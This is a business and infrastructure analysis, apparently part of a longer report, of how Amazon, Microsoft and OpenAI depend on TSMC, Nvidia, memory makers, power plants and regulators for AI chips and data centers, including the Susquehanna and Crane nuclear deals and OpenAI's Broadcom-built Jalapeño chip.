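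Once a generation of Trainium chips has sold out, Amazon has none to spare. If Nvidia stopped supplying it, Amazon would need more wafers from TSMC to replace the missing GPUs with its own accelerators. Nvidia would keep its share of TSMC's production and could sell those GPUs to another cloud company. Strong demand for Trainium therefore makes Amazon less vulnerable to customers' loyalty to Nvidia's GPUs, but more dependent on how much TSMC will make for it.

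Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to April 2026, and over half of them were Trainium. Trainium's share of the computing power was smaller than its share of the chips, because Trainium2 is much slower than Nvidia's recent chips. Each Trainium2 performs about 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, against about 4.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B200. If Amazon had received equal numbers of these two chips and no others, Trainium2 would have supplied about 22 percent of the added computing power. This figure is only illustrative, because the actual mix included other chips.

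Amazon is still adding GPUs. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in December 2026 that the company had the largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs in the world and would deploy 2 million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Jassy had said in October that AWS installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), which is about 2.25 million a year. At that pace, a million Nvidia GPUs a year would make up about 44 percent of new installations, or less if Amazon speeds up.

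Many AWS customers need those GPUs because they wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, got a model running on Trainium within a couple of months, with help from Amazon employees and AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's hardware. Another software company gave up even with help from Amazon's engineers, according to 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜要搶AI晶片生意 規模上看千億美元 台積電供貨成關鍵*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Amazon has since released a tool that automatically converts PyTorch programs into instructions for Trainium. PyTorch is the most popular AI framework.

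Switching may also save less than the difference in chip prices. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the initial cost of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, against about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia processor. After accounting for operating costs and usable computing power, it estimates an advantage of only about 14 percent. A customer who has to rewrite a large program might reasonably decide the switch isn't worth the effort.

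Trainium4 will also support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips at high speed. Amazon could then use the same rack design for Trainium and Nvidia hardware. The more it relied on that design, the more Nvidia could influence systems built around Amazon's own accelerator.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Jassy said in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that Amazon might sell Trainium to other companies. On October 29 he told investors that sales would begin in late 2027. Amazon did not name a buyer, price or volume, and Ehsan (2026) notes in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that it did not specify a chip generation. SemiAnalysis understands that the plan covers Trainium3. Amazon intends to sell complete systems first because most large customers want equipment they can use immediately.

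TSMC's capacity limits how many chips Amazon can sell. Jassy said that advanced chip companies all use the same manufacturer and that "everybody gets an allocation." DeSantis has also named supply from TSMC as the main challenge. Amazon has to divide its allocation between outside buyers and AWS, and Jassy expects it to review the split "probably every year." Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports his view that a sale brings in money sooner, but a chip in Amazon's cloud earns more over the five or six years it works.

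AWS could already use more chips than it can get. In July, Jassy said AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. Selling Trainium chips to outside customers will therefore mean turning away some cloud customers unless TSMC increases Amazon's allocation. Investment analysts quoted in 世界新聞網's *亞馬遜要賣自研AI晶片 年營收上看千億* expect outside sales to make Amazon order more from TSMC and rely more on Alchip.

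The sales would also give Amazon some leverage over other developers, because Amazon would decide who received the limited supply of chips from TSMC. A company that built its data centers around Trainium would depend on Amazon for its next order, and Amazon could offer it fewer chips at any yearly review.

Designing its own chips has not protected Amazon from rising memory prices. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that expensive components, including memory, added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, bringing it to about $220 billion.

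### The campus beside the Susquehanna reactors

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania has two reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,500 megawatts. Talen Energy operates the plant and owns 90 percent of it, and an electric cooperative owns the rest. In March 2024, Amazon paid $650 million for a data center campus that Talen had developed next to the plant. Amazon acquired the land and buildings but no share of the reactors. Talen agreed to supply the campus with up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant.

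A direct supply would let Amazon expand without waiting for new transmission lines. It would also avoid most transmission charges, because the grid operator would not count the campus as a customer. The campus would take its power before it reached the public grid, but the reactors would stay connected to that grid, and Talen would sell the rest of their output through it.

The plant's interconnection agreement with the local utility, PPL Electric, and the regional grid operator, PJM, allowed Talen to supply 300 megawatts to the campus in this way. In June 2024 PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, to approve an increase to 480 megawatts.

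The utilities American Electric Power and Exelon objected, arguing that the campus would benefit from the grid even if it drew no electricity from it, because the grid keeps the reactors' voltage and frequency stable. They estimated that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year in transmission costs that the campus avoided. Talen replied that the campus would not use the transmission system and that protective equipment would stop it from drawing grid power if the reactors failed.

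FERC rejected the increase in November 2024 by two votes to one. FERC allows departures from PJM's standard interconnection agreement only when a specific reliability concern, a new legal issue or another unusual circumstance makes them necessary, and the majority found that PJM had not shown such a need. It did not decide whether the $140 million estimate was correct or ban direct supply. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, calling the decision a setback for reliability and national security.

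The FERC majority's legal ground was narrow, but it had a good practical reason to insist on it. Other reactor owners were considering similar deals, and approving special terms for Susquehanna would have made it harder to refuse them elsewhere. The region could then have ended up with a policy on who pays for the grid without having debated it.

Talen could not avoid FERC by disconnecting the plant from the grid. Federal rules require reactors of this kind to have a power supply from the transmission network for their safety equipment. Talen also needed the grid to sell the electricity Amazon did not use.

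### From direct supply to grid delivery

FERC upheld its decision in April 2025. Two months later, Talen and Amazon announced a new contract for up to 1,920 megawatts, running through 2042. Talen must supply the full amount by 2032 and expects about $18 billion in revenue from the contract. The companies planned to reconfigure the plant's connections in spring 2026 so that its electricity would go to the grid and PPL would deliver power to Amazon. Amazon can also use the contract to supply other data centers in Pennsylvania.

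With a direct supply and no backup from the grid, the campus would have lost its main source of power if both reactors stopped. It now gets its power through the grid, so it depends on PPL's lines instead. Amazon also has to pay for delivery, which it had hoped to largely avoid.

In a separate, broader case, FERC found in December 2025 that PJM's rules for co-located loads (large electricity users beside a power plant) were unjust and unreasonable because they did not set clear terms. It ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service. The first lets a data center reserve a fixed amount of grid power, the second provides a fixed amount that PJM can interrupt, and the third provides interruptible power until the utility finishes the equipment needed for full service.

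A 960-megawatt data center beside a reactor might reserve 200 megawatts of guaranteed grid power. It would pay transmission charges on those 200 megawatts, and if the reactor failed, it would have to shut down the other 760 megawatts of demand or find another supply for them. It would also contribute to services that keep the grid stable. These rules accept the utilities' argument that a co-located data center uses the grid, but let it pay for less transmission if it accepts less power in an emergency.

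Although Amazon owned the campus and Talen controlled the reactors, the two companies could not increase the campus's power supply on their own. A developer that builds next to a power plant needs shorter power lines, but it still needs approval from the grid's regulators and operators as long as the plant depends on the grid.

### X-energy and the plants Amazon owns

Amazon has also invested in new reactors. In October 2024 it led a funding round of about $500 million for X-energy, an American company that designs small helium-cooled reactors. X-energy's reactor, the Xe-100, would produce 80 megawatts, about one-sixteenth as much as a Susquehanna reactor. Amazon and X-energy want to bring more than 5,000 megawatts online in the United States by 2039. That would take more than 60 Xe-100s, and X-energy has not yet put one into commercial operation.

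The first project under this plan is Cascade, near Richland, Washington. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, would own and operate the plant. Amazon is helping to pay for early development and has the right to buy electricity from the first four reactors. Amazon and Dominion Energy, the local utility in Virginia, have also agreed to explore building a small reactor there. Neither plant will supply power before the 2030s.

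| Supply | Size | Owner | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW for Amazon | Talen, with a cooperative | Reactors operating; contract signed in June 2025, with full supply due by 2032 |
| Cascade, Washington | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | Energy Northwest | Planned for the 2030s |
| Dominion project, Virginia | At least 300 MW | To be decided | Agreement to explore the project signed in October 2024 |
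| Gas plants and batteries, Indiana | About 3,000 MW | An affiliate of the utility NIPSCO | Agreement announced in November 2025; new plants planned |
| Sunstone solar, Oregon | 1,200 MW | Amazon | Bought in early 2026 from a bankrupt developer, before construction |

Sunstone is the only large plant in the table that would belong to Amazon. Amazon's existing generation consists mainly of solar panels on its buildings and diesel generators that back up its data centers. The company has more control over its data centers, since AWS owns or has long-term leases on most of its capacity, according to Jassy.

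These projects are small compared with the growth in Amazon's data center power capacity. Amazon says AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, an average of 325 megawatts a month. Cascade's first four reactors would together cover about one month of that growth.

X-energy's reactors would also create a new dependence on uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary reactors need. American companies produce very little of it. Russia has been the main commercial supplier, but the United States banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024, with waivers until the end of 2027. Unlike Susquehanna's reactors, an Xe-100 needs fresh fuel continually, so it would lose power sooner in a shortage unless its operator kept a large stock on site.

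### Where Amazon is still exposed

Nvidia has lost some of its leverage over Amazon. If Nvidia refused to sell it GPUs, most of the work on Bedrock could continue, but Amazon would still lose a large share of its new accelerators, along with customers who need CUDA. Amazon can more easily use Trainium to negotiate GPU prices than to replace GPUs altogether.

TSMC has gained the most influence, because it now limits AWS's own growth and will also limit Amazon's outside sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have leverage as customers because they could leave Amazon with unused chips if they broke their commitments. Other customers would probably take many of those chips, though, while computing power remains scarce. At Susquehanna, PPL has kept a position that it would have partly lost if the plant had supplied Amazon directly.

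If TSMC or Nvidia cut Amazon off, AWS would still run as before a day later, but after a year its growth would depend on whichever supplier was still delivering. Like Google, Amazon could take back chips it rents to customers and use them for its own models, but this would hurt Amazon more because renting out computing power is its main AI business. If PPL's connection failed, the Pennsylvania campus would switch to backup power immediately, but Amazon could recover within a year, as Google could at Meitner.

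FERC can refuse the terms on which a plant supplies a data center. At Susquehanna, its refusal changed the route and cost of Amazon's power but did not reduce the amount, and the contract that followed covers four times the 480 megawatts FERC had rejected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, can go further and order them to close for safety reasons. But now that Amazon has agreed to take its power through the grid, such an order would not by itself shut down the campus.

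## Microsoft: Maia chips and a restarted reactor

Microsoft controls less of its own supply than Google or Amazon does. Its Maia accelerators run some of its AI services, but Nvidia's GPUs still handle most of the computing. The owner of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island is preparing to restart it because Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity, but Microsoft has no stake in the plant. Microsoft also rents computing capacity from smaller cloud companies, several of which have delivered late.

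In 2024 Microsoft told the European Commission that only Google was vertically integrated at every layer of AI and that all other companies had to rely on partnerships, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*. Regulators were examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI at the time, so Microsoft had a reason to play down its own reach. Its description was nevertheless accurate then and is still mostly accurate now.

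### From Maia 100 to Maia 200

Microsoft introduced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. TSMC manufactured it on a 5-nanometer process. Microsoft began designing the chip in 2019 for image processing. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company was still only testing it internally. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, ran on it.

Microsoft planned to install a successor, code-named Braga, in 2025. That June, Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) reported that the chip would be at least six months late and fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* lists the reported causes as design changes OpenAI wanted, instability in simulations, and the departure of chip designers. Throughout the delay, Microsoft had no accelerator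 of its own that could replace Nvidia's.

Microsoft launched Braga as Maia 200 in January 2026. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process, and each one has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Korean newspapers named SK Hynix as the memory's only supplier. The investment bank BNP Paribas expected Marvell and Broadcom to benefit from the program too, according to *Microsoft Challenges Nvidia Supremacy with Maia 200 AI Chip*.

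Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that the first chips went to Iowa and that the Phoenix area would be next. By August, Microsoft had made only tens of thousands and was using them in two American data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Hits Highest Level This Year*. Google planned to make more than 3 million TPUs that year. In November, Microsoft announced that Maia 200 was in volume production and running in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to IT之家's *微软自研芯片 Maia 200 投入生产* (2026).

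### Microsoft's performance claims

Nearly all the published performance figures for Maia come from Microsoft.

| Chip | Microsoft's claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | Three times the 4-bit performance | Amazon's Trainium3 |
| Maia 200 | Higher 8-bit performance | Google's Ironwood |
| Maia 200 | 30 percent more performance per dollar | The newest hardware Microsoft already had |
| Maia 200 | 30 to 40 percent lower operating cost | Nvidia's best hardware, running OpenAI's and Microsoft's models |
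| Maia 200 | Up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt | "Leading" GPU systems, in Teams and Copilot |
| Maia 300, due in 2027 | 40 percent more tokens per megawatt | "Leading" GPU systems |
| Maia 300, due in 2027 | Up to seven times the tokens per rack | A Maia 200 rack |

The first three claims come from Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*. In *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, outside analyst DeMichillie (2026) also judged the chip technically competitive with Google's and Amazon's, a more modest assessment than Microsoft's.

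Engineers have questioned the claim of 40 percent more tokens per megawatt, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Such a figure depends heavily on the test, because an accelerator that answers many users at once produces more tokens for the same power but makes each user wait longer. The comparison means little unless both systems run the same model at the same speed per user, and the phrase "leading GPU-based systems" does not identify the rival hardware.

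Part of the expected sevenfold gain per rack comes from doubling the number of accelerators. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft Maia 300* notes that the new rack holds 96 and the old one 48, so the gain per accelerator is at most 3.5 times. Maia 300 has about 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200 and 1.36 times its arithmetic performance. Both are below 3.5, so some of the gain must also come from networking, software and more compact number formats, whose usefulness varies by model.

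### What "multi-gigawatt" would require

Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 in October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026), TSMC will make the chip's computing dies on a 2-nanometer process, and each chip will carry eight stacks of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. In *Microsoft Will Scale Azure Maia System To Multi-Gigawatt Deployments In 2027*, chief executive Satya Nadella calls Maia 300 "our biggest bet yet on our own silicon." He plans to make Maia the main inference system for Microsoft's own products.

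In August, Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips for delivery in 2027 and ultimately wanted more than a million, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft plans to unveil next-generation AI chip in September*. A full rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 300,000 chips would use about 520 megawatts and a million would use 1.74 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

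Andrew Wall, Maia's general manager, said the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our program" but gave no others. Microsoft may have ordered more than the reports suggest, or it may reach several gigawatts only after 2027. Rani Borkar, who runs hardware for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, said the transition would take years, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, citing Axios. This makes the second explanation more likely.

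Even 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million stacks of HBM4, which Microsoft must buy from the same three companies that supply Nvidia. Microsoft has made more progress on packaging, signing a long-term agreement in November for Intel to package future Maia chips, according to Astera's *Microsoft доверила Intel производство корпусов для собственных чипов*. Intel's method, EMIB, joins dies through small silicon bridges and competes with TSMC's CoWoS. If CoWoS capacity ran short, Microsoft could have Intel package its chips, but it would still need a foundry to make the dies.

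Microsoft has also avoided a dependence on Nvidia's interconnect technology that Amazon accepted. Maia 300 uses Ethernet both within and between racks, and Ethernet equipment is sold by many companies. Amazon plans to support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion in Trainium4.

For now, Maia handles a small share of Microsoft's AI work. Nvidia's hardware handles most Copilot-related tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that Maia will account for only about 10 percent of Microsoft's spending on AI chips by early 2027, as *Microsoft бросила крупнейший вызов Nvidia* (2026) reports. Microsoft doesn't rent Maia to outside customers. It has discussed supplying Anthropic, but they had not agreed on a deal by October.

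### Rights to OpenAI's chip designs

Microsoft may also be able to use chip designs from OpenAI, which is developing an accelerator with Broadcom. Under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030. Under separate terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property for data center hardware but gave up any claim to its consumer devices. In November 2025, Nadella confirmed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's work on chips.

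Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft kept a license to OpenAI's models and products that runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. It is unclear from the public summary whether the hardware rights continue on the same terms.

Even if they do, Microsoft could not start production from OpenAI's designs alone. A chip designed with Broadcom is likely to contain Broadcom's circuit blocks, which OpenAI cannot license to others without Broadcom's permission. Microsoft would also need its own production slot at TSMC. The rights are more useful as a source of ideas for Maia, and they could spare Microsoft's engineers some of the trial and error that delayed Braga.

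### The contract behind the Crane restart

In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart Unit 1, a reactor it owns at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. Unit 1's owner had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. The plant's other reactor, Unit 2, partly melted down in 1979, but Unit 1 was undamaged. Constellation said it would rename Unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center.

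Microsoft will buy all the electricity from the 835-megawatt reactor to match what its data centers use in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Virginia and the Chicago area, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. Constellation will feed the power into PJM's grid instead of sending it to Microsoft on a private line, so the data centers would stay on if the reactor stopped.

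The contract matters more to Constellation than to Microsoft's daily operations, because it gives a reactor that closed for lack of revenue a buyer for two decades, which makes it easier for Constellation to borrow. In 2024, Constellation estimated that the restart would cost $1.6 billion, and the federal government has since lent it $1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Energy secretary says grid must be built for 'peak demand'*. Microsoft has therefore helped bring back a large power plant without paying for the repairs or taking responsibility for the reactor.

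Constellation needed approval to use the grid as well as to run the reactor. Crane was previously not expected to connect until 2031. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to Crane from one of its plants in Philadelphia. These rights determine how much of a plant's output PJM can count on when demand is highest. Constellation had them to transfer because it already owned a plant in the region, which a newcomer would not have.

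In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed Constellation to store fresh fuel at the site. Eric Epstein, who lives nearby and directs the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, told The National that no company would pay for fuel if it thought the license might not come (*Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward*, 2026). The purchase shows that Constellation is confident, but the NRC said it was still reviewing the restart. In September, the NRC and the Energy Department's financing office found that the project would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). The NRC still had to complete its safety review and authorize operation.

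Constellation aims to have Crane generating electricity before the end of 2027 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). Crane is one of three closed American nuclear plants whose owners are pursuing restarts with federal support (Larson, 2026, *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*). Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Crane is also small compared with Microsoft's growth. Nadella told investors in January 2026 that the company had added nearly a gigawatt of data center capacity in one quarter.

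### Gas plants that others would own

Microsoft's largest gas plans of 2026 also relied on other companies. In March, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 were negotiating exclusively with Microsoft over a plant in West Texas that Bloomberg put at about 2,500 megawatts. The same month, the data center developer Crusoe announced plans to build a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, with a power plant on site. Neither project was supplying Microsoft with electricity at the time.

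On-site generation would make Microsoft less dependent on the grid but give the plant's owner more leverage over the data center than Constellation will have. Chevron produces gas in West Texas, so it might control both the fuel and the turbines. If Chevron stopped supplying a site without a full grid connection, the servers there would shut down.

### Why Microsoft rents computing capacity

Microsoft has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars with neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out Nvidia GPUs. Mat McBride, an executive vice president, said in June 2026 that demand had forced the company to borrow GPUs from competitors, according to 聯合新聞網's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

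Nadella had earlier said that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" because it lacked power for them. Microsoft needed finished buildings with electricity, which a better accelerator could not provide. Some neoclouds had such buildings or expected to have them soon. IREN, for example, had been a cryptocurrency company with large sites before it turned to AI in 2023. Microsoft hoped that renting from such a company would save it the years needed to find land, connect it to the grid and build.

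Several of those companies then ran into the same delays.

| Provider and site | Agreement with Microsoft | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IREN, Texas | $9.7 billion, four data centers | Microsoft accepted the first in August; the fourth lacked backup generators and cooling in late October |
| Nebius, New Jersey | $17.4 billion | About 140 MW may slip to 2027 |
| Nscale, Britain | About $3 billion | Microsoft canceled in October because the grid connection would come years late |
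| Nscale, West Virginia | Preliminary plan to lease 1.35 GW | Microsoft withdrew |

The details on IREN and Nebius come from satellite images and estimates by the research firm Aterio, reported by ServerNews in *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*. IREN's co-chief executive, Dan Roberts, said the latest schedule change followed Microsoft's request for a different network design. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that late deliveries by outside providers had lowered the company's spending, and Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion.

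Some Microsoft executives now regret these contracts, and the company is concentrating on its own data centers. They also worry about strengthening competitors, since CoreWeave, an early supplier, hired several of Microsoft's staff and later signed a contract with OpenAI. But owning a site does not speed up its grid connection, so it saves time only if the developer started years earlier. Renting saves time only if the landlord already has power. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026 builders had started only half of the data centers due to open by the end of the year, and Oracle, a much older company than the neoclouds, has had delays too.

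Microsoft still leases data centers, and over the past year it took on more than $200 billion in new lease commitments, some of them with neoclouds. It can choose the chips when it leases a building for its own servers, but when it rents GPUs from a neocloud, it has to accept Nvidia's hardware. Renting from neoclouds is Microsoft's fastest way to grow, but it has increased the dependence on Nvidia that Maia is meant to reduce.

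### If a supplier refused

Nvidia has lost a little bargaining power over Microsoft but could still stop most of its expansion. If Nvidia ended deliveries, the GPUs Microsoft had already installed would still work. A year later, Microsoft would have added Maia chips and AMD accelerators, but given Maia's expected share of spending, it would need several times as many wafers from TSMC to replace the missing Nvidia chips. Like Google and Amazon, Microsoft could take back chips it rents to customers, but none of them would be its own design.

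Maia has made Microsoft depend more directly on TSMC and SK Hynix, and it will do the same with Intel when Intel begins packaging the chips. Microsoft also depends on neoclouds to run the buildings that house some of its computing. The research firm Gartner estimates that four-fifths of neoclouds may merge or close by the end of 2030. If one failed and its creditors shut a site, Microsoft would immediately lose the computing there and might need months to move the work elsewhere.

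The NRC can keep Crane closed. Microsoft would then lose a long-term supply contract and a source of low-carbon power, but no data center would shut down. State and local authorities can delay Microsoft's computing more directly. In New Jersey, the builder of Nebius' site had trouble getting permits for its generators and then for the fuel cells meant to replace them. Regulators also fined it $1 million for running generators without approval. Texas could have a larger effect, since IREN's four data centers and Crusoe's planned campus are there and the incoming governor wants to pause data center development.

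## OpenAI: a chip designed with Broadcom and data centers built by others

OpenAI is integrating vertically without the profits that Google, Amazon and Microsoft earn from their other businesses. According to leaked accounts cited in HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, it took in about $13 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. It has designed an accelerator with Broadcom, but it needs outside investors to help pay for the chips, and it needs to house them in other companies' data centers.

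### Who does what on Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled their inference chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. OpenAI's engineers planned its architecture around how their language models run. Broadcom turned that plan into a manufacturable design and supplies the network chips. TSMC makes the processor dies, and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, builds the servers. Only OpenAI will use the chips and servers, according to TechCentral.

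Broadcom also buys the memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with both memory makers in October 2025, but for Jalapeño it relies on memory Broadcom has reserved. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the company has secured enough wafers, memory and substrates (the bases chips are mounted on) to meet its sales forecasts for 2027 and 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. If those supplies fell short, Broadcom would decide how to divide them among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

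In June, OpenAI claimed that Jalapeño would deliver "substantially better" performance per watt than the best existing hardware. It was still measuring the chip's final performance and promised a technical report. Tan claimed only that the chip was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell or Google's TPUs.

OpenAI's engineers gave more detail in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, each Jalapeño chip performs up to 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and is rated at 700 watts. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs about 15 quadrillion at 1,400 watts, so on paper Jalapeño does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt. OpenAI also compared the memory bandwidth of 128 linked Jalapeños with that of an Nvidia rack, which holds only 72 GPUs. The unequal chip counts exaggerate the difference, but each Jalapeño still has nearly twice the bandwidth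 of one of those GPUs.

These are maximum ratings, and real workloads fall well short of them. OpenAI also reported better measured results than Nvidia's in fast-response inference, but those results come from the company itself, as do most of Microsoft's figures for Maia. Blackwell is also a generation older than Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system Jalapeño will compete with once deployed.

### Nine months to tape-out

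OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. HotHardware puts the usual time for a high-performance chip at two to three years.

Some of the early planning probably came before the nine months to tape-out. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI was already developing an inference chip with Broadcom. Samples were running in OpenAI's laboratories by June 2026, so if they took about four months to manufacture, tape-out came no later than February 2026 and the nine months began by May 2025. But OpenAI says it was using one of its AI models, o3-mini, on Jalapeño's design in early 2025.

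OpenAI attributes the speed to its own AI models, close work between its hardware and software teams, and Broadcom's expertise, according to Engadget's *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom*. OpenAI has not said how much time the models saved.

Chip engineers describe circuits in code, which software converts into small standard blocks of logic called cells. In November 2026, OpenAI explained that the models had rewritten this code to do the same calculations with fewer or smaller cells. One redesigned multiplier took about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced cell area by about 13 percent in the unit that handles parallel tasks and 10 percent in the unit that multiplies matrices. Tests on finished chips confirmed that the new circuits worked.

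Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip. For example, if the two units together covered 30 percent of the die, shrinking each by 11 percent would shrink the die by only about 3 percent.

### Whether AI-assisted design weakens the chip chokepoint

If AI models can do the work of scarce chip engineers, more companies could design their own accelerators and fewer would need Nvidia's. OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. The company had never produced a chip, but it had working samples within about two years of the first reports of its partnership with Broadcom.

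OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one, which suggests they can do more than refine existing designs. But OpenAI acknowledges that designs made from scratch could leave out features of the originals that did little for speed. The test also accepted designs up to 16 times the size of the original, which would be far too wasteful for a commercial accelerator.

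The effect of AI assistance on Jalapeño varied widely between the stages of production.

| Stage | Effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Circuit code | Smaller arithmetic units, one of them faster |
| Layout and optimization | Some tasks went faster, but OpenAI gives no figure |
| Checking the circuits | Models ran the checks, using Synopsys' software |
| Broadcom's circuit blocks and networking | Still supplied by Broadcom |
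| Wafer production | No faster, though a smaller die yields slightly more chips per wafer |
| Memory and packaging | None reported |
| Data center and power | None reported |

Faster design mainly threatens companies that sell design expertise. Broadcom could lose some work if OpenAI's models also learned to do physical layout, although OpenAI would still need network chips from Broadcom or another supplier. Synopsys may become more important because OpenAI is working with it to train a model specifically to operate Synopsys's design software.

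Established chip companies can use the same tools, so a newcomer gains little on them if both improve at the same rate. OpenAI says its models improved parts of AMD's main GPU design by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, speed and area, and made about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

Cheaper design could strengthen TSMC, because more companies would have finished designs and compete for the same wafers. Google still depends on TSMC despite using AI to design TPU circuits. The timing of OpenAI's next chip suggests that design speed is no longer the main limit. HotHardware reports that OpenAI expects the chip in 2028, about two years after the planned deployment of its first, even though OpenAI says it can design a chip in nine months.

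### From samples to 10 gigawatts

OpenAI planned to deploy its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. Broadcom named Microsoft as one of the companies whose data centers would house the chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI & Broadcom unveil 'Jalapeno', their custom AI chip for LLMs*. By early December, OpenAI had not announced that any of the chips were in commercial service.

On December 1, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks with SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, about a site for about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. OpenAI would lease the data center, and SB Energy was still looking for loans to build it out. At 700 watts each, 300 megawatts could power at most about 430,000 chips, and the actual number would be lower because processors, networking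 and cooling also use power.

Those 300 megawatts would be 3 percent of the plan OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025, which was to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. In September 2026 Tan said he could see more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI through 2028, most or all of it using the next version of Jalapeño. That would leave nearly half of the plan for 2029. Tan spoke only of visibility, though analyst Patrick Moorhead called Broadcom's pipeline "committed capacity, not aspiration" in Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026).

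Tan also told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips, but that he wasn't sure customers would have data centers ready for them (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

OpenAI would also have to pay for them. In June, investors led by Apollo provided $35 billion for a gigawatt of Broadcom-based computing for Anthropic, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $350 billion. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and the company expected to miss its fourth-quarter target by nearly 20 percent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *Broadcom Aktie vor dem 9. Dezember*. At that rate, the full plan would take all of OpenAI's revenue for seven years.

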